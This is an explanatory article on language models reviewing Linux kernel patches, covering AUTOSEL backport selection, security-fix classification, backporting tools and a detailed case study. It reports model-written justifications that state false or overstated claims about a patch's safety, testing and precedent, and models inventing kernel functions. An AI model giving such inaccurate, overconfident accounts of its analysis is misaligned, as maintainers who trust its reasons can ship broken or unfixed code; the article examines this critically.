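# Using language models to review security-relevant patches, and how far their justifications can be trusted

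## What is handed over when a language model reviews a patch?

A patch is a proposed change to a program's source code, usually with a message that explains it. Before a project accepts a patch, a reviewer reads the change, checks whether it does what its author claims, looks for damage elsewhere and gives a verdict. Large language models now do part of this reviewing, either alone or inside a tool that lets them open the project's files. They return a verdict and usually some reasons for it.

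The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on supercomputers, phones and watches. Its patch review is unusually easy to observe because developers send most patches to public mailing lists and argue about them there.

### From an email to an old kernel

Suppose that a driver, the part of the kernel that operates one kind of device, lets programs give the device a name. The driver and its bug are invented, but the patch has roughly the form of a real one:

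```
demo: check the length of a device name before copying it

The first byte of a name message holds the length of the name.
demo_set_name() copies that many bytes into a 32-byte buffer without
checking the length, so a longer name overwrites the memory behind
the buffer. Refuse names that do not fit.

Fixes: 4f1c9a7be210 ("demo: let programs name a device")
Signed-off-by: Ada Example

 static int demo_set_name(struct demo_dev *dev, const u8 *msg)
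 {
 	int len = msg[0];

+	if (len > sizeof(dev->name))
+		return -EINVAL;
+
 	memcpy(dev->name, msg + 1, len);
 	return 0;
 }
```

Lines that begin with a plus sign are new. A program passes the driver a 256-byte block, which starts with one byte giving the length of a name, followed by the name itself. `memcpy` copies that many bytes into `dev->name`, which has room for 32. The length can be as high as 255, and the old code never compares it with 32. A 200-byte name therefore overwrites 168 bytes of kernel memory beyond `dev->name`, and an attacker who chooses those bytes well may gain control of the machine. The patch makes the driver reject any name that does not fit.

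The last two lines of the message matter to everyone who handles the patch later. `Fixes:` identifies the earlier change that introduced the bug, and `Signed-off-by:` names the person who certifies the patch and takes responsibility for it. Reviewers add their own lines. The patch that documented how the Linux kernel project assigns numbers to security fixes reached a fourth version and carried the names of four reviewers and three people who signed off.

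A language model cannot sign off on a patch. *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* (Tom's Hardware) describes an April 2026 Linux policy under which contributors disclose a model's help with an `Assisted-by:` line, and the person who submits the code is responsible for any bugs in it.

After review, the maintainer in charge of that part of the kernel merges the patch into the code for the next release. In several parts of the kernel, a fix is held back until it passes automated tests. It's FOSS reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that an automated reviewer called Sashiko also examines the patches on the mailing lists. A new release appears every eight or nine weeks.

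Many machines run older kernels, so the project maintains stable trees, which are supported older lines of the kernel that receive only fixes. Applying a fix to one of these lines is called backporting. If the bug in the naming driver is several years old, every supported line since then may contain it, and someone has to backport the patch to each, adjusting it where the surrounding code differs. A backport can also cause a regression, meaning that it breaks something that worked before.

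If the bug is a security hole, it should also get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Many organisations use the catalogue to decide what to install and how fast.

### Four decisions about the same patch

Models now help with four decisions about a patch like this one, and each can go wrong in two directions.

The first decision handed over is whether the change is safe to merge. If the model wrongly approves a patch, a new defect goes into the next release and everything people build from it. Wrongly rejecting a good fix sends it back for another round while the bug stays in place. That delay has become more dangerous for security fixes. Greg Kroah-Hartman maintains the stable trees and works on the kernel's security team. His slides, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, give the mean time to exploit a vulnerability as 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus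 7 days in 2026. The negative figure means that attackers, on average, strike before the fix is out.

Whether to backport a patch is a separate decision, because a patch can be right for the newest kernel and wrong for an old one. In an older version of the naming driver, the code that calls this function may not handle an error, so one refused name would leave the device locked until the next restart. Backporting the patch would then harm people who chose a stable tree to avoid such surprises. Wrongly deciding not to backport leaves the hole open in the older kernel after the fix has shown attackers where to look. This second error is common enough to show up in CVE records. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), a study of kernel CVEs, found that newer kernels get their patches sooner while older ones keep unresolved CVEs. AUTOSEL, the tool that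 proposes patches for the stable trees, has used language models for this choice since 2025.

Someone also has to decide whether a patch fixes a vulnerability. The kernel's security team does not mark or announce security fixes, as *Linux CVE assignment process* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026) explains, so others must pick them out from ordinary changes. If they wrongly label a patch as a security fix, other people waste time on it. *Linux CVE workgroup* (Melotti, 2025) describes a cloud provider that cannot reboot its machines, where engineers must decide for each CVE whether to ignore the fix, backport it or apply it to the running kernel. When reviewers miss a security fix, anyone who installs only the fixes listed in the CVE catalogue will not get it.

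The fourth decision is whether a proposed repair works. If the reviewer rejects a repair that works, the hole stays open until somebody writes another. Accepting one that doesn't work is probably worse, because the hole stays open and people stop looking for it. For example, if the naming driver had a second function that copied names in the same way, the patch above would not fix it, and a reviewer who read only the changed lines would not notice.

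The four decisions call for different levels of caution. A model that answers yes in unclear cases is tolerable for deciding which patches get a CVE, where the kernel's own team also tends toward yes. The same bias would be dangerous in deciding what to merge or whether a vulnerability has been fixed.

### A right verdict with a wrong reason

The reasons a reviewer gives for a verdict are its justification, while evidence is a result that another person can check without trusting the reviewer. For the naming driver, good evidence would be a reproducer, a program that triggers the bug on demand by sending a 200-byte name. The unpatched kernel would log a memory error, and the patched kernel would refuse the name.

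Kernel developers now ask for this kind of evidence. According to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026), people who find a bug with AI must stick to verifiable facts and test both the reproducer and their proposed patch. If the tool cannot produce a working reproducer, maintainers should seriously question whether the bug exists.

Now suppose a model reviews the invented patch and correctly recommends it as a security fix for every stable tree that contains the driver. Its justification is that the driver stores the length in a signed variable, which can hold negative numbers, and that the new check prevents a negative length from turning into an enormous one when it reaches `memcpy`.

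`len` cannot be negative, because its value comes from a single unsigned byte, which is always between 0 and 255. Values of 33 and above cause the problem. The explanation is still plausible, because `len` is a signed variable, negative lengths have caused real bugs in other programs, and the new check would stop a negative length.

A maintainer who uses only the verdict comes to no harm. One who acts on the reason can make several mistakes:

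- In one older tree the variable is unsigned. On the model's account that tree has no bug, so the maintainer leaves it out, and a name of 200 bytes still overwrites 168 bytes there.
- In another tree the patch does not apply cleanly. The maintainer writes a smaller fix, which makes the variable unsigned and omits the check. The hole is exactly as wide as before.
- Whoever writes the CVE entry from the same text sends administrators looking for negative lengths, which no program can send to this driver.

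The diagnosis is the part of a justification that names the defect and explains how it arises. In the example, the verdict is right but the diagnosis is wrong, and a project that scored its model on verdicts alone would record a success. The verdict-diagnosis gap is the difference between how often a reviewer's verdict is right and how often its diagnosis is. Rough estimates of model error do not reveal this gap. In slides for another talk, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman estimates that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time, without separating false verdicts from false reasons.

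A maintainer can hand over only the sorting of patches, or the work of understanding them too. If the model only sorts a queue, and a person then reads each patch and works out the defect independently, the model's reasons hardly matter. If the person reads the model's explanation instead of the code, they are also relying on the model to understand the patch, and may sign off without knowing what it fixes.

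### Why maintainers delegate at all

Linux kernel maintainers have too many patches to read. By Kroah-Hartman's count, 5,221 developers contributed 78,209 changes to the kernel in 2025, or 8.9 an hour, and 50 changes a day went into the stable trees. Maintaining those trees means reviewing about 100 patches a day, according to *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025), a report on a talk by the stable maintainer Sasha Levin. One old kernel series, 5.10, had by then received more than 31,000 backported changes.

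The load has since grown. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, contained 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers (Corbet 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*). Version 7.3, released in October 2026, contained 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers (Vaughan-Nichols 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*), an increase of 31 percent in changes. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, estimates that reports to the private security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day within two years (cited in Tom's Hardware).

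Models generate a good part of this review work. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that AI had driven between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one development cycle, and that those patches were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, 2026). His team obtained access to several models to help with review, but Vaughan-Nichols reports his assessment that they "can only do so much".

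Press coverage focuses on the number of CVEs, which is easy to misread. In August 2026 Kroah-Hartman posted a graph of the CVEs fixed in each release. Tom's Hardware estimates from the graph that releases fixed roughly 500 CVEs through much of the 6.x series, more than 1,000 in version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in 7.2, and that 7.3 could exceed 2,000 if the trend continues. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) estimates from the same graph about 1,200 for 7.0 and already nearly 2,000 for 7.2.

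None of these is a count of holes that an attacker can use. The kernel project has assigned its own CVEs since February 2024, and it assigns them liberally. The project states in its policy, quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Kernel Project Becomes CVE Numbering Authority*, that "almost any bug might be exploitable" at the level where the kernel works, and that people may not notice this when they fix the bug. A bug that only triggers a kernel warning can qualify for a CVE, according to notes on a talk by Kroah-Hartman in Kernel Recipes' *live blog day 1 afternoon* (2024). The change of policy alone greatly increased the numbers. Melotti gives about 20 kernel CVEs a month before it and about 60 a week after.

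Even the timing of CVE publication can mislead. Over two days in July 2026 the project published 432 CVEs, which alarmed readers of the oss-security mailing list. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied there that he had spent part of a weekend catching up on a review queue after six weeks of conferences and holidays. He added that an organisation can compare the files each CVE concerns with those it builds into its kernel, and that on a normal system only about 10 percent of the CVEs then need attention.

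Better tools are finding old bugs, so the rise also does not show that new code has become worse. Kroah-Hartman describes it as the repayment of old debt, but warns that comparison with earlier years is hard because the project began tracking CVEs only in 2024.

A good argument for the liberal policy is that developers cannot know the circumstances of every system that runs their code. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but has no part in assigning kernel CVEs, made this point in the same mailing-list discussion. He thinks the case is stronger now that AI has become good at turning minor bugs into usable attacks. But the policy leaves cloud providers, distributors and device makers to decide which entries matter to them, and filtering by file name is only the first step. The CVE count is therefore a fairly good measure of how much reading there is to delegate, though a poor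 one of danger.

It is unclear whether the load will ease. In July 2026 Kroah-Hartman expected at least 18 more months of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026), by November the maintainer of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, was seeing more AI-written fixes than new AI reports, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, took this as a sign that the trend may be reversing. Those fixes are also patches that somebody has to review.

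## How do models choose the fixes that go into older releases?

Authors can ask for a kernel patch to go into the stable trees by adding a `Cc: stable` line to the commit message. Many never do, and fixes without that line are easy to miss among thousands of ordinary changes. AUTOSEL looks for these fixes after they are merged and proposes them for backporting.

In *Quote of the week*, Ts'o (2026) notes that neural networks have helped to find fixes for long-term kernels since as early as 2018. He argues that anyone who wanted to ban all code built with AI tools would have to go back to the kernel in Debian 8. Since 2025, the selection tool has also generated reasons for its choices.

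### From keywords to word counts

According to Corbet, the first AUTOSEL searched the messages of merged patches for certain keywords. Such a search would pick the naming-driver patch if "overwrites" were on its list, but would miss it if the author had written "handle long names" instead.

Levin and the computer scientist Julia Lawall presented a neural version in 2018. In a mailing-list message of March 2023, Levin called its design "pretty stupid". The network looked at which of the roughly 10,000 most common words appeared in the patch's message, along with some measurements of the code from a program named cqmetrics. It returned a score, and Levin set the threshold high. Another developer, Eric Biggers, had hoped for a confidence rating. Levin answered that there was no confidence to report because the result depended mostly on the author's writing style, so two people who fixed the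 same bug with the same code could get different results.

In the same discussion, Tarreau defended searching for fixes after the merge. Developers sometimes learn only later that a small change removed a bug by accident, so they couldn't have tagged it as a fix at the time.

### How the 2025 version works

Levin (2025) announced a complete rewrite of AUTOSEL in May 2025. The new version first turns every commit (a recorded change) in the kernel's history into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new commit arrives, the tool computes its embedding and searches the history for the closest matches.

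Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the comparison. Suppose the naming-driver patch becomes (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), an old fix that checks the length of a network packet becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0.3), and an old patch that renames a variable becomes (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). One common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

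Here |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. The naming-driver patch scores 0.99 against the packet fix and 0.27 against the renaming, so the search returns the packet fix.

A language model then reads the new commit alongside the similar old ones. Corbet reports that Levin included this step because models tend to make things up when they lack an answer, including kernel functions that do not exist. With the history available, a model can look up earlier cases and cite them to support its decision.

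Similarity to an earlier fix doesn't guarantee that a patch will work in an older release. Even if the packet fix went into every stable tree without trouble, the naming-driver patch would leave the device locked in a tree whose code cannot handle a refused name. The model has to read the old tree to notice this problem.

AUTOSEL has several models judge each commit, including Claude and models from OpenAI and NVIDIA, because Levin thinks they have different strengths and weaknesses. If enough of them vote for a backport, AUTOSEL proposes the patch on a mailing list. The stable maintainers then decide whether it goes into a stable tree. The patch's author and the maintainers of the affected code also receive the proposal and can object.

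At first, only the person who ran the tool saw its explanations. Kicinski, who had been puzzling over the latest proposals, asked where he could read the explanations. Levin replied that he had not stored them, since anyone could run the same query again and get a very similar one. But a second run is a weak substitute for a record, because it produces new text and may not repeat the first run's mistakes. Kicinski suggested putting the explanation in the email, below the line that separates the message from the code, and Levin began doing so in the 6.16 development cycle. Git drops text in that position when someone applies the patch, so reviewers see the explanation but it does not enter the kernel's permanent history.

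### Why so many proposals are wrong

Stable maintainers have to review roughly 100 patches a day, of which Levin estimates five to ten are suitable for backporting. When suitable patches are this rare, even an accurate tool will propose many unsuitable ones.

Take a day with 7 suitable patches and 93 unsuitable ones. Levin's announcement gives no error rates, so the two used here are assumptions. Suppose AUTOSEL finds 90 percent of the suitable patches and wrongly picks 10 percent of the others:

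- right proposals: 0.90 × 7 = 6.3
- wrong proposals: 0.10 × 93 = 9.3
- share of proposals that are right: 6.3 / 15.6 = 40 percent

The tool judges nine patches in ten correctly, and most of its proposals are still wrong. The share depends heavily on how often it picks an unsuitable patch:

| Unsuitable patches wrongly picked (assumed) | Right proposals a day | Wrong proposals a day | Share of proposals that are right |
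|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | 9.3 | 40% |
| 5% | 6.3 | 4.7 | 58% |
| 2% | 6.3 | 1.9 | 77% |
| 1% | 6.3 | 0.9 | 87% |

Kicinski complained that the first large batch from the new version had "easily 50% of false positives," though he called this a very subjective feeling. On the assumptions above, a tool that wrongly picks about 7 percent of unsuitable patches would produce that rate, so his figure is compatible with a fairly good classifier. But he also thought the batch was much worse than the previous one, and the rarity of suitable patches does not explain a decline. In the thread, Levin asked which batch he meant and gave no figure of his own.

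Having several models vote could help a lot. If three models each had the assumed rates and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would find 97 percent of the suitable patches and wrongly pick only 2.8 percent of the rest, so about 72 percent of proposals would be right. Real models will do worse, because they all read the same message by the same author, and the same phrase will often mislead several of them.

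Whether 40 percent is tolerable depends on the reader. A stable maintainer who reads 16 proposals instead of 100 patches avoids most of the day's work but misses one suitable patch every day or two. The author of an unsuitable patch gets an extra email and has to explain why the patch should stay out of the older release.

Developers gain the least from AUTOSEL when their colleagues already tag their own fixes. Suppose authors have tagged six of the seven suitable patches, which leaves only one for AUTOSEL to find. At the same assumed rates, it would make an average of 0.9 correct proposals and 9.3 wrong ones, so about 9 percent would be correct.

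A developer who posts as ljs made a related complaint when Kroah-Hartman announced the rewrite as a way to find patches that people "forgot to tag". He wrote that all the patches AUTOSEL had picked from one of his series were pointless, and called for a little humility. Kroah-Hartman answered that the tool exists because many subsystems do not tag anything, and that those which tag properly can ask to be left out. This did not fully answer the objection, because ljs had been changing a part of the kernel that he does not control, so he could not opt it out. He would rather make maintainers follow the tagging rules. He also said he had not objected to the picks on the mailing list because they were not wrong. If other developers do the same, counting objections will understate the number of useless backports.

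### What the proposals look like in 2026

On 20 April 2026, Levin posted 85 proposals within three minutes in the thread *PATCH AUTOSEL 6.18* (Levin, 2026). A second thread, begun a few minutes later, grew to 349 messages and repeated some of the patches. The explanations now appear under the heading "LLM Generated explanations, may be completely bogus". Levin agreed to label them after a developer, in July 2025, found false claims in one about the kernel's suspend code.

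The analyses have also become very long. A two-line fix to a sound driver came with more than 150 lines of analysis. The model works through nine phases: the commit message, the changed code, the file's history, the mailing-list discussion, the callers of the changed functions, the state of the older trees, the importance of the subsystem, the risks, and a final decision. It ends by listing what it checked and sometimes what it could not check.

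One of the better examples concerns the kernel's tracing code, which keeps a separate buffer for each processor. When a processor first comes online, the kernel allocates its buffer and then sets a bit to show that the buffer exists. On some hardware, another processor can read the new bit before the buffer's address is visible to it, follow a null pointer and crash the kernel. The patch makes all processors synchronise before the bit is set. The model traced the faulty code to a change from 2016, found more than 30 places that read the bit in this way, and compared the surrounding lines in several stable trees to check whether the patch would apply. It also noted that nobody had reported such a crash in ten years. It rated the case "borderline-positive" and voted yes.

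A maintainer can check most of this quickly, and it is far more than the 2018 network provided. But among the reasons for backporting, the model wrongly listed the tracing maintainer Steven Rostedt's authorship of the patch. Vincent Donnefort wrote it, as the model had correctly identified in its first phase, and Rostedt only suggested the approach. The error is small, but it matters because the model used the author's standing as evidence that the patch was safe.

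For this patch and at least two others, the model reported that bot protection had blocked it from the main mailing-list archive. This gap is serious because developers use the mailing lists to warn each other about patches.

At least four proposals went out with no explanation, only the line "Error: Failed to generate final synthesis". One was a timer fix by the kernel developer Thomas Gleixner, and it shows what a model can miss even when the bug is real.

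A program could repeatedly set a timer for a moment that had already passed. Each time, the kernel set the hardware clock to its shortest delay. On a fast machine, it did so again before the interrupt arrived, so the interrupt never came and the processor appeared to lock up. Gleixner's patch added a flag to show that a shortest-delay interrupt was already pending, and the kernel left the clock alone when the flag was set.

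About an hour after the proposal, Gleixner asked Levin to hold the patch back because it failed to clear the flag in several places. A second patch corrected this but had not yet reached Torvalds's tree, so a search of that tree could not have revealed the problem. Gleixner (2026), in *PATCH stable backport*, explained that a leftover flag could make the kernel miss timer interrupts, and that several people had reported stalls. With the first patch alone, a stable tree would have replaced one kind of hang with another.

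The April batch from AUTOSEL also included a patch by Daniel Golle that stops the kernel from forwarding network frames which a switch has already forwarded in hardware. The model's explanation opened with the claim that it now had "all the information needed for a complete analysis". Golle replied within 15 minutes that the patch should not go into version 7.0, because it only makes sense with a later commit that introduced the hardware forwarding. Levin dropped the patch a month later.

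In both cases, an author happened to read the email and remembered what else the patch needed, which protected the stable trees. Levin has no such safeguard when the author has moved on to other work.

### Picking out the security fixes

The kernel's CVE team also has to search commits for vulnerability fixes, and it has trouble finding people for the job. Those with the right skills can easily find more rewarding work, as Corbet reports from Levin's talk. Humans working alone fall behind, miss important vulnerabilities and sometimes flag bugs that are not vulnerabilities. Levin therefore built a commit classifier that shares much of AUTOSEL's machinery, but its model looks for commits that resemble earlier vulnerability fixes.

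Comparing a patch with earlier fixes should work best for familiar kinds of bug, since a new kind has few earlier fixes to resemble. A match is weak evidence that a bug is dangerous, because the project assigns CVEs liberally and many of the earlier fixes are therefore for minor bugs. Distributors who want to know which fixes are urgent need a finer way to sort them.

Li, Pu and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one in *What Do They Fix?*. Their tool, DualLM, sorts security patches by the type of memory bug they fix. It separates out-of-bounds accesses and use-after-free bugs from everything else. An out-of-bounds access reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, as the naming driver does. A use-after-free bug occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already given back. Attackers favour both types. Of 69 public exploits for Linux and Android since 2020, 38 used a use-after-free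 bug and 24 an out-of-bounds access.

In the first of DualLM's two stages, a large language model reads a patch's title, message and changed lines, along with six worked examples. The instructions tell the model to answer no unless it is completely sure that the patch contains reliable hints about the bug type, such as a new length check, which is typical of an out-of-bounds fix. They also tell it to trust the code over the message if the two conflict.

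Patches without reliable hints go to a much smaller model, which the researchers trained on program slices. A slice contains only the lines of a function that are connected to the change. For example, one kernel patch made a function return early for a certain address, and its message said only that the hardware register behind the address was write-only. The slice follows the address through several calculations to a `memcpy` many lines later, where the kernel could copy more data than it should. The small model got this patch wrong when given an ordinary slice, which included dozens of unrelated lines.

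DualLM correctly classified 87.4 percent of a set of CVE patches that the researchers had checked for quality. It scored about 24 percentage points higher than SID, an older tool with fixed rules, and 21 points higher than TreeVul, which uses only the changed lines.

Li and colleagues then ran DualLM on 5,140 recent kernel patches. It flagged 111 as fixes for one of the two dangerous types of bug, and manual checking confirmed 90, so about one flag in five was false. This is a good result for a rare class, especially as many of the 90 patches had descriptions that did not clearly indicate what they fixed. The researchers wrote programs that triggered two of the bugs and turned one into a working attack. But the test does not show how many fixes for dangerous bugs were among the 5,029 patches that DualLM did not flag.

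The method also assumes that somebody has already separated security patches from ordinary ones, so any mistakes in that step add to its own. The large model depends on what patch authors write. Among 227 security bugs that SID had identified, about 91 percent of the patches contained direct or indirect hints in the title or message. Silent fixes, which lack such hints, are harder for the model, although help would be most valuable there.

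A model can also label a patch correctly but misdiagnose the bug. For example, the naming-driver patch belongs under out-of-bounds access whether the length is too large or negative.

### Adapting a fix to older code

Gleixner's second patch did not apply to version 7.0 or anything older, so he adapted it by hand and posted the result the next morning. Tools can now do some of this work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on kernel bugs, calls backporting the only kernel repair task with robust automation. Backporting is easier to automate because the original patch already contains a correct fix, and the tool only has to transfer it. Without such a patch, language models repaired at most 6 percent of 80 hard kernel crashes.

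The survey cites FixMorph, a tool that derives rewriting rules from a patch without a language model and correctly backported 75 percent of 350 patches. Such figures are hard to compare because each group of researchers has used its own patches and definition of success. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools on the same 1,234 cases, and FixMorph did substantially worse under these common rules. PortGPT, in which a language model uses tools and revises its patch in several rounds, remained among the strongest.

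The amount of rewriting made the biggest difference. Yang and colleagues distinguish four types of case, which the naming driver can illustrate:

- **Type I:** the old driver has the same code, and the patch applies unchanged.
- **Type II:** the function has moved to other lines.
- **Type III:** the old driver calls the field `dev->label`, so the patch must use that name.
- **Type IV:** the old driver cannot handle an error at this point, so the new code must shorten the name instead of refusing it.

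The best success rate was 85.2 percent for Type I and 24.0 percent for Type IV, so the tools are most reliable on the patches where maintainers least need help. In one Type IV case, the original patch passed a new setting through a data structure that did not exist in the older code. A correct backport had to pass the setting through four functions instead, and even the best tool failed. In general, tools most often failed by putting the change in the wrong place, implementing it badly, or missing necessary changes elsewhere.

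Comparing a backport with the human-written one is a poor test of whether it works, because a different patch may be equally good and a similar one may fail when run. *BackportBench* (2025) therefore supplies runnable tests for backports in several programming languages. Yang and colleagues built tests for 45 of their cases, and PortGPT passed 80 percent of them. Comparing its patches with the human-written ones also gave a score of 80 percent, but the two methods disagreed on two cases. On 29 of the harder cases, the researchers let PortGPT use the results of running its patches, and it fixed only some of its failures.

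## What did one model-written justification get wrong?

On 7 July 2025, AUTOSEL proposed a power-management patch for Linux 6.15. The proposal email (Levin 2025, in *PM*) contained a language model's verdict, "YES", and seven numbered reasons for it. Within two days, one developer called the reasons falsehoods, another described Levin as a "non human entity", and the maintainer who had accepted the patch found a mistake in it.

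The patch, Linux commit 12ffc3b1513e, does not fix a security hole. The case matters for security because security fixes reach older kernels through the same proposals, with the same kind of explanation. It is also unusually easy to check, since the code, the objections and nearly four months of corrections are public. But it is a single case that people noticed because somebody complained, so we can't tell from it how often such justifications are wrong.

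### What the patch does

When a desktop computer suspends, the graphics card loses power but main memory doesn't, so the driver first has to copy the card's memory into main memory. If main memory is almost full, the kernel can make room by moving other data to swap, a reserved area on the disk.

Suppose a computer has 16 GB of main memory, programs are using 13 GB of it, and an AMD graphics card holds 6 GB of data that must be copied to main memory before the computer suspends. Only 3 GB of the card's data will fit. The kernel could make room by moving 3 GB of program data to swap, but without the patch, it stops using swap before it asks drivers to prepare for suspend, so the copy and the suspend both fail. A user reported a failure of this kind in *Suspend fails when ram usage is high*, on a computer with an AMD card, 16 GB of memory and Linux 6.1.6.

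The kernel cannot safely leave swap on, because code that waits for swap may wait forever once the disk is asleep. Hibernation is even riskier, because the kernel saves a copy of memory to disk and then switches the computer off. In *PM / Hibernate*, Rafael Wysocki, who maintains the power-management code, described an older bug in which the kernel reused parts of swap while saving this copy. The saved copy contained no record of the reuse, so the computer woke up with corrupt memory.

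Two functions control the switch. `pm_restrict_gfp_mask()` stops requests for memory from starting disk transfers, which puts swap out of reach, and `pm_restore_gfp_mask()` allows them again. Mario Limonciello, a developer at AMD, changed when an ordinary suspend calls them:

- **Before the patch:** swap off, prepare devices, suspend devices, sleep, wake devices, swap on.
- **After the patch:** prepare devices, swap off, suspend devices, sleep, swap on, wake devices.

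AMD's driver copies the card's memory during the prepare stage, so it can now use swap. The patch also changed the order of steps when the system wakes up, which Limonciello does not mention in the message.

Limonciello (2025, in *PM*) posted the patch on 13 June. Wysocki (2025, in *PM*) accepted it for version 6.16 on 26 June, after a user, Lucian Langa, had tested it on two kernel versions. AUTOSEL proposed it for 6.15 eleven days later. Limonciello had deliberately not asked for a backport because he wanted the patch to settle for about one release cycle first, although he knew that AUTOSEL might pick it up sooner.

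### Seven claims and the code

Much of the justification is accurate. The model correctly explained why suspend failed and where the patch moved the call that turns swap off, though most of this was already in Limonciello's message. The errors were in what the model wrote about the safety of the patch, whereas in the naming-driver example it misdiagnosed the bug.

Eric Biederman, a longtime core kernel developer, objected to nearly every line. He sent two replies within 20 minutes on 8 July, and the table is based on the fuller one, Biederman (2025), in *PM*.

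| Claim | Biederman's objection | What the code and the other evidence support |
|---|---|---|
| It fixes a regression | Nothing indicates that this ever worked | Biederman is right on the available evidence |
| It is small and contained | Changing how layers of the kernel interact is neither minimal nor self-contained | It is small, with 11 lines added and 11 removed. It is not contained, because it affects suspend, hibernation and every driver's prepare stage |
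| The risk is low | Nobody has analysed code that may expect the old behaviour | Biederman is right, and the model's argument for low risk is false for one hibernation path |
| It is obviously correct | It is not obvious to him what is going on | Biederman is right. The author and the maintainer had both missed mistakes |
| It is well tested | It is three weeks old, with no sign that anyone ran the kexec part | Two users had tested it, but "well tested" goes too far |
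| It resembles earlier backports | Which ones? | The model named none. A similar backport exists, and it caused a deadlock |
| It handles error paths properly | Nothing in the change concerns error paths | Biederman is wrong about the change, but so is the word "properly" |

The most serious error is easy to miss. In its description of the "minimal" changes, the model wrote that the patch removes "now-redundant" calls from the hibernation code. One of them was not redundant, and the changed lines are enough to show it. Slightly shortened, they read:

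```
 int dpm_suspend_start(...)
 	error = dpm_prepare(state);
 	...
+	pm_restrict_gfp_mask();
 	error = dpm_suspend(state);

 int hibernation_snapshot(...)
 	console_suspend_all();
-	pm_restrict_gfp_mask();
 	error = dpm_suspend(PMSG_FREEZE);
```

The patch makes `dpm_suspend_start()` turn swap off before calling `dpm_suspend()`, and deletes the line that `hibernation_snapshot()` relied on to do this. But `hibernation_snapshot()` calls `dpm_suspend()` directly, so with the patch, swap stays on at this point in hibernation. The model's argument for low risk fails because it assumed swap would still be off before `dpm_suspend()`.

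Limonciello evidently also believed that the call was redundant, since he deleted it. In his first reply, Biederman dismissed this whole part of the justification as "Completely wrong" but did not say which statement was false. Wysocki's corrections in July did not restore the call, which stayed missing until September.

Pavel Machek, another kernel developer, had challenged the word "contained" within seven hours of the proposal. Machek (2025), in *PM*, wrote that the patch changes the environment in which drivers run. Limonciello accepted that point, because swap is now available to every driver during the prepare stage. He did not expect regressions but thought only wider testing, in 6.15 or 6.16, would reveal any. Biederman overstated his case when he denied that the change was small. A day later he described it as small, though neither simple nor obviously correct.

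An earlier comment on Launchpad, the bug tracker for Ubuntu Linux, comes closest to supporting the claim that the patch fixes a regression. According to the comment, version 6.7 would move the driver's memory allocation into the prepare stage, and the kernel turned swap off "too soon" for data to be moved into swap when memory was low. But the user reported the problem on 6.1.6, an older kernel, so the change in 6.7 did not create it. Limonciello said people had complained about it for years. None of this evidence identifies a version in which suspending with full memory worked.

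The evidence on testing is mixed. In his first reply, Biederman asked what evidence there was of any testing, a few lines after acknowledging the `Tested-by:` lines. He had a better point about kexec, which starts a new kernel from a running one. The patch changed a kexec branch that can later return to the old kernel. That branch also calls `dpm_suspend_start()`, so it now turns swap off too. Baoquan He (2025), in *PM*, had noticed the kexec change in June and alerted David Woodhouse, who had worked on that branch. Woodhouse (2025), in *PM*, replied that he had added a self-test, but did not report running it with the patch.

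The model's justification referred to earlier backports without identifying them, so the claim could not be checked as written. One of them may have been a patch by Limonciello that cites the same two bug reports and was also sent out for a stable tree. It let AMD's driver copy the card's memory earlier, while swap was still available. Limonciello explained when he corrected the patch that it had helped with several memory problems but exposed a deadlock when a program was using the card as suspend began. If AUTOSEL had retrieved this patch, the precedent was a reason for caution. The patch also changed only AMD's driver, whereas the new one affected all drivers.

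Biederman was wrong about error paths. One of the added calls is below the label `Recover_platform`, where the code goes when a suspend attempt fails, and Limonciello's message mentions error handling. The model listed three added calls as proof that the patch handled these paths properly, but within three days Wysocki had moved one of them and removed the other two. The model had put this claim under the heading "Critical Timing". Biederman could not see what it had to do with timing, and the text below the heading does not mention timing, although the mistake Wysocki found the next day was a timing mistake.

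Biederman was also harsh about the links to the bug reports, calling them "completely corrupted". They were ordinary GitHub abbreviations, such as `ROCm/ROCK-Kernel-Driver#174`, and both full links were higher up in the same email. The abbreviations were still a nuisance because nobody can click on them in an email.

### Levin had not read the explanation

Levin agreed that the explanation was flawed and said he had not read it. He usually treats the output as a "Yes/No" signal, and often looks at the reasons only when he does not fully understand why AUTOSEL selected a patch. Here he thought Limonciello's message was clear enough, because it described suspend failures on AMD cards and the patch clearly fixed a problem.

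He also defended the process. People review and test the patches by hand before they enter a stable tree, he wrote, just as they did during the eight years when AUTOSEL gave no explanations. He does not correct a bad justification, because it is only meant to give some idea of why the tool marked the patch for review. If the justification is bogus, he drops the patch. He then asked whether Biederman objected to the patch itself, since Biederman's concerns so far had been about the explanation.

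The question was mostly fair, although Biederman had already raised doubts about side effects and testing. He answered it directly the next day, saying he thought the patch needed much more use in the newest kernel, probably for about a release, before anyone backported it. He also doubted Levin's account of manual review. He wrote that some testing happens, but he suspected that people glance at many proposals and ignore them because they do not understand the change or think it too minor.

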